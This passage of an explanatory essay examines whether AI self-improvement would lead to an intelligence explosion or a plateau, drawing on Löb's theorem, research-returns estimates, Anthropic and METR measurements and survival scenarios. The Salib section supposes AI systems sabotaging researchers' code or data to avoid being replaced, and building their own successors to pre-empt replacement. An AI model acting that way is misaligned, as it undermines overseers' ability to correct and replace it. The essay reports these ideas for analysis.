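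For modern AI, the bigger difficulty is stating the axioms, because nobody can write down an exact description of the world in which a language model works. Self-modifying systems therefore test changes instead of proving that they help. However, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on a programming test is a poor guide to how well it can keep improving itself.

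### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Relying on proof creates a further problem when the successor also relies on it, as Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose a machine acts only after proving an action safe, and aims to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms.

1. The machine can't check each of the successor's future actions in advance. If it could work them all out, the successor would hardly be more intelligent.
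2. It has to use a general argument instead: the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe, and whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe.
3. Since they share the same axioms, the machine needs to prove that "if our axioms prove X, then X is true" for every relevant statement X.
4. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about X only if they can already prove X itself.
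5. The machine therefore can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable in general. If it simply assumed that they were, and added this as a new axiom covering its own proofs, it could prove anything, including that 0 = 1.

A machine can still trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own. It could start with ten extra layers of axioms and give each generation one layer fewer. But this would allow only ten generations of trusted successors, each able to prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this decline, but these have strange side effects. One of them commits the machine to believing that the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent.

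Löb's theorem is an obstacle to certainty, which an expected-utility maximiser doesn't need. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper sketches the first proofs that some expected-utility maximisers would have no reason to change how they make decisions.

The simplest of these proofs concerns an agent that chooses in advance what it would do in every situation. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. If results depend only on that behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

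Demski and colleagues consider this unsatisfying, because a realistic agent can't settle every future choice in one calculation. Their version for an agent that makes its choices one at a time has to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proofs also assume that thinking takes no time or resources, so the agent already thinks as well as possible and would gain nothing from becoming more intelligent. The results are therefore about whether it would keep its goals and its way of deciding, and don't show whether greater intelligence would be worth the time and resources it takes.

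### Salib's argument that AI would refuse

The law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reasons not to. People worry that a more capable AI might have different goals and push humans aside to achieve them. Salib points out that an AI should have the same worry about its successor.

Salib gives two reasons why copying an AI's goal into its successor could fail. One is that the goal may refer to the AI itself. If the goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that the AI makes, a successor with the same goal will try to maximise its own production, and the two will compete for steel.

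Training also doesn't reliably give an AI the goal that its designers had in mind. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys that it couldn't use. Similarly, training an AI to make paperclips might leave it with the goal of bending metal. If it trained a successor to make paperclips, the successor might discover that casting them is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI wouldn't value them for their own sake, because its goal was to bend metal.

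A commenter suggested that an AI could avoid the problem by modifying itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib, writing as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered that the modified AI might still have different goals, and would then want to keep them.

Salib therefore predicts a pause at roughly human level. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance AI research, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to give an AI the right goals. If AI acquires these three abilities in the same order, it will see the danger before it can improve itself, and will wait until it can control its successor's goals. The resulting plateau would be temporary and would not depend on diminishing returns.

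Suppose a successor has probability q of sharing the AI's original goal. It would achieve g times as much of that goal as the AI would if it shared it, and none of it otherwise. A maximiser should then build the successor when q × g is greater than 1. If the successor would be twice as productive, a probability of just over 50 per cent is enough. Salib's argument therefore works only if the risk is large compared with the gain, which is most likely when the gain is small or the AI's goal is limited.

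Small steps don't necessarily make the process safer. If every step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 steps is only 37 per cent. An AI that values output without limit would still take all 100 steps if each raised its productivity by 5 per cent. It would know that its goal would probably change, but its expected output would rise about 48-fold.

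The risk also depends on the kind of improvement. Salib admits that faster hardware is relatively safe, though an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice, and running much faster could change the AI's priorities. Exact copies need no new training, but they may compete with one another if each copy's goals refer to itself. Some software changes, such as Schmidhuber's faster subroutine, might be provably harmless. Salib's argument is much stronger against retraining and building new models, because training can produce new goals. An AI that refused both could still redesign its scaffold, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly.

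A general refusal to self-improve would be hard to sustain, because if some AI systems care about preserving their goals and others don't, the ones that don't will improve themselves first. People can also train the next system regardless of what the present one prefers. Salib accepts this but suggests that AI systems might cooperate to prevent it, for example by adding errors to researchers' code or corrupting their data. They would have another motive to do so, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

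But the prospect of replacement could also make an AI more willing to take a risk. If people are 60 per cent likely to replace it with something that doesn't share its goal, the AI can expect only 40 per cent of the output it would otherwise achieve. If building its own successor would prevent this, a successor twice as productive would be worth building at any probability of success above 20 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent needed without the threat of replacement.

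The best AI systems are now far better at mathematics than the average person, but this doesn't test Salib's prediction, which applies only when the AI itself decides whether to improve. Developers made the decision to train those systems.

### Whether the agent has to be an exact maximiser

A real AI might not maximise expected utility. The usual argument that it would is that any other agent can be exploited. Suppose an agent has B, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could charge it a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It would then have B again and three pennies fewer. According to the argument, a capable AI would avoid this.

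Bales (2023, *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*) argues that this doesn't follow. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have circular preferences like these, yet they survive in competitive markets. Fixing such preferences takes effort that an AI could spend on something more useful, and people who want to exploit it can usually find another way. Exact maximisation is also impossible to compute in any detailed model of the world, so Bales expects advanced AI to approximate it at best.

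He also describes a drawback that applies directly to self-improvement. An AI with the circular preferences above might build a successor that preferred A to C, rather than C to A. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would regard as paying to make things worse. This undermines Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will want to remove their own irrationality, because a system with inconsistent goals may prefer to keep them.

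Most of the arguments about cost don't need an exact maximiser. An AI that only roughly weighs costs against benefits would still invest more with a larger budget, and less with a short deadline or a successor it can't trust. Exact maximisation matters in close cases, such as when θ is only slightly above 1/B, and when a tiny chance of an enormous gain decides the outcome. Bales also notes that any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. To predict whether an AI would improve itself, we therefore need to know what it values, not just that it is a maximiser.

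Approximation can make an AI pass up improvements to itself that an ideal maximiser would make. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that an agent can't choose its computations perfectly, because finding the best sequence is itself a hard computation, and so is deciding how much effort to spend on finding it. Researchers therefore use short-sighted rules that count only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Suppose an AI applies such a rule to an improvement that takes two steps. Each step lowers utility by 5 units, and the benefit of 50 units comes only after both. An ideal maximiser would take both steps and gain 40 units overall, but the short-sighted AI would never take the first one.

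## What measurements of AI research show about returns

How much an AI system could gain by improving itself depends on the returns to AI research. Researchers can partly measure these returns because people have been improving AI for decades. The central number is the returns parameter, r.

### Estimating r from past progress

If research and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates that AI efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies has risen about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and research 1.24 times, so r is 1.07.

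Both growth rates are uncertain. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, which differ by more than a factor of ten. The table shows the r that each estimate would give by itself.

| Efficiency measure | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2× | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed level of performance | 2.7× | 1.15 |
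| Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09× | 0.10 |

The efficiency of running models matters most for self-improvement, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can support. But the estimate of this efficiency comes from the prices of a few freely downloadable models over a short period. Prices also fall for reasons other than better algorithms, such as cheaper hardware, and the estimate is meant to exclude those effects.

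The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 from the other changes. Computing power grew enormously in those years, so some of the apparent improvement in software came from using it on larger computers. That part of the gain might not continue in a project with a fixed number of chips, in which case the usual estimates of r would be too high.

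The choice of research measure matters just as much. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that measure would raise r from 1.07 to 4.4. If the measure also includes the computing power used for experiments, it grows about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8.

Estimates of r based on headcount can also be too low or too high. They are too low if new employees contribute less than experienced ones, because research effort has then grown more slowly than headcount. If AI tools already do part of the work, effort has grown faster than headcount and the estimates are too high.

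Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Their range for r was 1 to 4. They thought that AI researchers could find ways around two bottlenecks: the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need.

Tadepalli compares this range with several others. Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of 0.83 for chess programs (range about 0.53 to 1.12). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, found 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Most of the central estimates are above 1, but they are not independent. For example, Tadepalli's figure for research growth uses Ho and Whitfill's data on OpenAI's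 staff.

### How far the improvement could go

An r above 1 doesn't show how much progress would follow, since software might soon reach a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, therefore combined r with estimates of how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over and how far software is from its limits at that point. Their central estimate of r was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

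These forecasts require software to have a lot of room for improvement, because past progress came from bigger computers as well as better software. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year, both close to recent estimates, effective computation grows about 12-fold a year. Software alone would have to become about 1,800 times as efficient to match three years of this growth, and about 70 billion times to match ten. A ceiling at 1,000 times today's efficiency would therefore prevent even the three-year version, whatever the value of r.

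### Why capability and efficiency both matter

The usual calculation of r treats a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

- **Capability** is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
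- **Efficiency** is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

These definitions differ from everyday usage. If an AI writes better code with the same computing power, in the model this is a gain in efficiency, because better work on a task is equivalent to more work on it.

However efficient AI becomes, the tasks that only people can do still limit the total. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research can exceed what people would do alone by at most a factor of

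1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61. At that value, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks, 370 when it can do 90 per cent, and 130,000 when it can do 99 per cent. Greater efficiency can't raise this limit, so AI has to become capable of doing more of the tasks for it to rise.

Making AI more capable isn't enough either, because the same chips provide more AI labour only if AI also becomes more efficient. Suppose a company's chips can do nine times as much research work as its staff. Even if AI learns to do every task, the chips have to spread their work over more tasks, so chips and staff together can still do only ten times what the staff can do alone.

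Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns parameter. With λ and β as in the idea-production equation, they are

r(efficiency) = λη / β

r(capability) = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. An explosion driven by software requires both η and μ to exceed 1.

The efficiency parameter is the 1.07 calculated above. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly from METR's time horizons:

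1. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year.
2. About 46 per cent of this growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power.
3. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. This figure assumes that long tasks become rarer in a regular way as their length increases.
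4. Dividing the resulting rate of automation by the growth of research, and adjusting for σ, gives a capability parameter of 3.45.

The estimate in step 3 is fragile because it depends on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes tasks longer than one hour, the capability parameter falls to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, so that progress on one task can't make up for a lack of progress on another, the parameter falls to about 0.5, and capability becomes the obstacle. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

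To allow for such uncertainties, Tadepalli calculated both parameters 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. The median for efficiency was 1.07, and 95 per cent of the results were between 0.45 and 2.52. For capability, the median was 2.01, and 95 per cent of the results were between 0.60 and 8.22. The capability median is lower than 3.45 because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths extend further below the main estimates than above them.

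| Parameters above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on which inputs he considered plausible. The range for efficiency is also wide enough to include both acceleration and a severe slowdown. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the tenth would take about four months at r = 1.07, four days at r = 2.52, and 1,000 years at r = 0.45.

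The more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle. It had the lower parameter in 80 per cent of simulations, and how fast it grew mattered more than all the other inputs combined. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for training new models and testing ideas, which Whitfill and Wu found might be impossible to replace with more thought. This omission makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Other simplifications have the opposite effect. In the model, AI never takes over every task, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task.

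### Feedback through money and chips

In Davidson and colleagues' model, revenue from better AI buys more hardware, which can make up for a software loop that is slightly too weak. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.1, so r is 0.91 and progress slows on fixed hardware. If every doubling of efficiency also brings in enough revenue to increase the number of chips by 7 per cent, the number of AI researchers rises by a factor of 2.14 instead of 2. This is just enough to keep growth steady, and a larger increase in chips would make it accelerate.

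Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli likewise found that the speed of automation matters, as well as how much of the work AI can already do. But factories and power stations take years to build, so feedback through hardware would probably be much slower than feedback through software.

### Anthropic's tests of AI research skills

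AI companies can also test directly how well their systems do parts of the research. *When AI builds itself*, published by the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, describes a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

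This is strong evidence that AI passed expert level at one research task without an immediate plateau. It doesn't measure r, because every model starts with the same code and nobody reports how much research went into improving the models. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was and doesn't apply to real training runs.

Whether returns diminished in this test depends on the measure. If the original code took 100 minutes, Opus 4's version would take 33 and Mythos Preview's about 2. Opus 4 would save 67 minutes and Mythos Preview only another 31, although its code ran 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. For a researcher with a fixed number of chips, the speedup matters more than the minutes saved, since it determines how many experiments the chips can run.

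Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and showed the models only the work up to each detour. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had chosen the better next step. It rated the best model's choice as better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

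The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the result doesn't show that AI has better judgement than people. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. An AI that replaced every human decision would improve many of the bad ones but worsen many of the good ones. To do better overall, it would have to recognise the bad decisions without knowing how the session ended.

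In a more complete test, AI agents investigated whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result possible for the strong model. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so success in a small experiment was an unreliable guide to what would help at the scale that matters for self-improvement.

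Speeding up some tasks has already made others the bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and reviewing that code became a new limit on progress. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that AI increased their output about fourfold, which the company also considered somewhat too high.

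### Systems that modify themselves

Some research systems now change their own software, so their results are closer to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built one of the best known, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with testing:

1. A programming agent reads its own code and proposes a change.
2. The changed agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
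3. If it still works, it joins an archive of earlier versions.
4. The system chooses a version from the archive to modify next. It favours high scores, but sometimes chooses a weaker version that might lead somewhere better.

Over 80 rounds of changes, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, raised its best score on a set of real programming problems from 20 to 50 per cent. The score rose by an average of about 0.4 percentage points a round, and the odds of solving a problem rose fourfold overall. Both figures compare only the first and last scores, so they don't show whether the later gains were smaller than the earlier ones. The system did worse when the agent that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout, which is some evidence that it became better at making improvements.

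However, the agent redesigned only its scaffold, and the language model inside it never changed. Ord expects this kind of improvement to run out quickly. A plateau in the agent's scores would therefore be weak evidence about what would happen if AI could also redesign and retrain the model.

Other systems do update the model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Absolute Zero, which invents reasoning problems, checks its answers by running code, and learns from the results. Another system, R-Zero, alternates between training a "Challenger" that sets problems and a "Solver" that answers them.

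Liu and colleagues distinguish the part of a system that changes from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects the changes. A system can get better in every round while its improver stays the same, as when an agent gains five points a round from the same training procedure. Its rising score therefore doesn't show that it has become better at producing gains. A fair test would give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting agent and the same computing power, then compare how much each improves it.

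### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

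The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because the tests understated the ability of its earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. As with Elo ratings, the result also depends on whether a point at the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down.

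METR had more evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important judgement here, that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR itself called this judgement substantially uncertain.

If the estimate is right, people are probably getting far more than twice as much work done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

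1. AI capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
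3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so labour has to increase further to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelvefold. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra's calculation assumes diminishing returns instead of measuring them. If the staff's figure and Cotra's calculation are both roughly right, returns to labour are already diminishing severely, since ten times as much labour only doubles the rate of progress. Progress has accelerated anyway because AI increased the supply of labour so quickly.

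This acceleration doesn't show that r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.7, λ is 1, and automation suddenly multiplies the amount of research by ten. Progress becomes ten times as fast, then slows as ideas get harder to find, but efficiency rises more than 200-fold before growth falls back to its old pace. An AI company early in this process would see a dramatic acceleration that the loop couldn't sustain.

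### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model had assigned this a probability below 4 per cent.

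All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

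| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Use the project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

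The straight-line forecast assumes that the recent pace of progress will continue. It doesn't require further acceleration, so it doesn't depend on r being above 1. But a shortage of computing power or a sharp fall in returns during the next year would make it wrong.

The methods also rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If METR's figure for all developers is the better measure, and AI caused 80 per cent of that acceleration too, the speed-up due to AI is a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

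The project's record is another reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised this estimate to 75 per cent. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely changed. The large revision in November shows that they consider METR's evidence important, but also that they depend heavily on a report whose main evidence they can't see.

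### Whether a plateau would be visible yet

None of the measurements up to October 2026 shows AI progress slowing even as the amount of research increases, as it would on a plateau. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic considers a stall possible but unlikely, because none of its measures of capability has started to level off.

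This counts against the idea that returns collapse as soon as AI matches human experts. Claude far exceeded expert speed at optimising code, and progress continued. But AI has not yet passed the best people at the whole job of AI research, which includes choosing what to investigate, so nobody has been able to measure the returns to intelligence well above human level in that job. Companies also added chips and staff throughout the period, which could hide a fall in the returns from software alone.

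Accelerating progress also does not show that a ceiling is far away. In the earlier example with r = 1.2 and a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting efficiency, percentage growth kept accelerating until efficiency had risen 167-fold. At that point, growth was the fastest yet, but the system could improve only another sixfold.

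## What AI could still do if intelligence levelled off

What would follow from a ceiling on AI capability depends on how high it is and which kinds of improvement it stops.

### Plateaus at three heights

AI systems might stop becoming more intelligent at about the level of the best human experts, moderately above it, or far above it. A system moderately above experts can solve problems that no expert has solved, but experts can still follow its solutions with effort. Chalmers called a system far above them AI++.

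| Intelligence levels off... | Self-improvement that is still possible | Sense in which self-improvement far above human level is infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| At about the level of the best experts | Cheaper, faster and more numerous copies that work together better | Impossible if the limit is a hard one, otherwise not worth the cost |
| Moderately above experts | A few gains in intelligence, then the same gains in cost, speed, number and teamwork | Possible but ending at a low level |
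| Far above experts | A long series of gains in intelligence, perhaps including an explosion | None, though it might be slow |

A plateau at expert level would fit Kruel's argument best, but AI has already passed experts at optimising code and has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The plateau would therefore have to be uneven, with AI far ahead of people in some fields and level with them in others. Chan and colleagues consider something like this possible, at least for a while, since AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it becomes superhuman in general.

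A plateau far above expert level doesn't support Kruel's argument. Intelligence presumably has some limit, but the change that Good predicted would already have happened by the time AI reached one that high.

### What a ceiling on intelligence leaves free

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed advantages that a digital mind could have over a human one. Electronic signals travel much faster than nerve impulses, and a computer can carry out far more steps in a row. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained system, whereas a human expert takes decades to educate. Copies that share a goal may waste less effort on rivalry. None of these advantages requires better thinking than a human expert's. Running costs can also keep falling after intelligence levels off, as long as engineers find more efficient algorithms or chips.

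A rough calculation shows how much these advantages could add up to at expert level. It makes four assumptions:

- One company's chips can do as much thinking as a million of the best human researchers. Chan and colleagues put the figure for a leading developer at "at least millions".
- Each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, the ratio in Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).
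- A copy that runs ten times as fast needs ten times as many chips, so the company can run 100,000 copies.
- Every copy has useful work to do all year.

The copies then do 100,000 × 10, or one million, researcher-years of thinking in a year. A company with 5,000 human researchers would need 200 years to do as much. Running fewer, faster copies would leave this total unchanged but finish long tasks sooner. A copy could do ten years of unbroken work on a single problem within one year.

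The first assumption may soon be too low. Amodei predicts that by about 2027, computing clusters will be able to run millions of copies of an AI at superhuman speed (Fortune, 2026). Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, efficiency improvements at even their current pace would also expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

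But research also needs experiments, and if their number stays the same, 200 times as much thinking speeds up research by much less than 200 times. Forethought considered an elasticity of substitution between 0.83 and 1 most likely for AI research. Under the earlier formula for combining thought and experiments, research would speed up about 7 times at 0.83 and about 14 times at 1. The gain could be smaller still if the work is hard to divide up.

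The calculation also assumes that AI matches experts at every part of the job. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which human labour limits the whole project if AI permanently lacks even a small share of the necessary skills.

If AI levelled off slightly below the best human experts, research could depend on human labour indefinitely. A plateau slightly above them could lead to an explosion in the amount of AI labour if efficiency improved fast enough, even though no copy would ever become much more intelligent than a human expert.

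### A decade of progress in a year

Faster research could cause serious problems even without an intelligence explosion. In Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up, AI reaches capability A(10t) after t years, when people alone would have reached only A(t). Each year brings a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, even though the curve keeps the same shape and the progress doesn't speed up research any further.

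For example, suppose people alone would make AI 2.5 times as efficient every year, which is Tadepalli's estimate for the recent past. At ten times the speed, efficiency would rise about 9,500-fold in a year. A company three months behind the leader would be as far behind as if it trailed by 30 months at the old pace, so Ord expects a winner-take-all outcome to become more likely. Each new model would also be a larger jump from the last, so society would have less opportunity to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. If a government needed two years to pass a law, AI would make 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time.

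A ceiling limits how long this can go on, but the speed-up also means AI reaches the ceiling sooner. If people would have taken 30 years to get there on their own, a tenfold speed-up would leave them three years to prepare for AI at that level. After that, research could make AI cheaper but not more intelligent.

AI whose intelligence had levelled off could still work on other sciences, though it might speed them up much less. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI may not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because scientists still have to run experiments, arrange supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. Anthropic points out that no amount of intelligence can immediately show what a drug does over decades of use.

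### Anthropic's stalled-trend scenario

In its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic described three possible futures, one of which is a stall. Its measures of AI progress have mostly followed exponential curves, but these could turn out to be the early part of S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It gave several possible causes:

- **Missing judgement.** More data and computing power might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design on which today's leading models are based.
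- **Shortages.** AI might need more chips, electricity or network capacity than anyone can build quickly.
- **An outside shock.** The supply of chips or electricity might suddenly fall.

These causes would produce different kinds of plateau. A lack of judgement would stop self-improvement at a low level, at least until somebody had the new idea. A shortage would slow it. A shock might interrupt it for a few years, but the interruption would not be evidence about the returns to intelligence.

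Anthropic expected major changes even if AI never improved again. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Fixing flaws then replaced finding them as the slow part of cyber defence. The company also thought that 100 people with today's AI could increasingly do the work of 1,000. This is mostly a forecast from a business that sells the product, but the vulnerability count is an actual result and shows that an AI system can have large effects at its present level.

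Anthropic considered the stall unlikely but thought it would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. In its second scenario, people still choose the research directions but AI does most of the work, so 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI builds its own successors and people mainly check the results. Anthropic was more worried about the second and third scenarios because they would leave less time to prepare.

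### Survival through a technical plateau

Could humanity rely on a plateau for its safety? In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways in which people might survive AI over the next few thousand years:

1. **Technical plateau:** the science is too difficult, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the necessary research.
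3. **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI that has destructive goals.

One argument for a technical plateau is that the idea of superintelligence may not make sense. Intelligence includes many abilities, such as learning, planning and creativity, and gains in each might not add up to a mind that is more intelligent overall. Cappelen and colleagues note a reply from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a being that thinks human thoughts a trillion times as fast as we do. This argument doesn't apply to such a being.

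They raise three objections to relying on a technical plateau. One is that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the returns to intelligence are high enough for that.

Their objection about numbers is much better. Millions of AI systems at roughly human level might control large parts of the economy and many weapons, and competition between them and people could destroy humanity. They call this "supernumerosity". The objection doesn't depend on any benefit from intelligence above human level, and a single company could supply that many systems once AI reached expert level.

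Cappelen and colleagues' remaining objection to a plateau is that AI has improved predictably with more computing power, so human-level AI is probably coming. Defenders of a plateau reply that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. AI agents that complete tasks lasting many hours are strong evidence against the claim about planning. Cappelen and colleagues add that these replies matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

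This survival story has a serious problem because it needs the ceiling on AI to last for a long period. The ceilings on Ord's list that could plausibly stop AI near human level are the less permanent ones, and a new invention could remove them at any time.

A technical plateau also has to be low enough to rule out both catastrophic misuse by terrorists and AI that turns against people. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider a case in which relatively weak AI systems cause human extinction over hundreds of years. They don't count this as a technical plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to cause extinction. Their definition depends on how dangerous AI is, so AI could stop improving without reaching a technical plateau.

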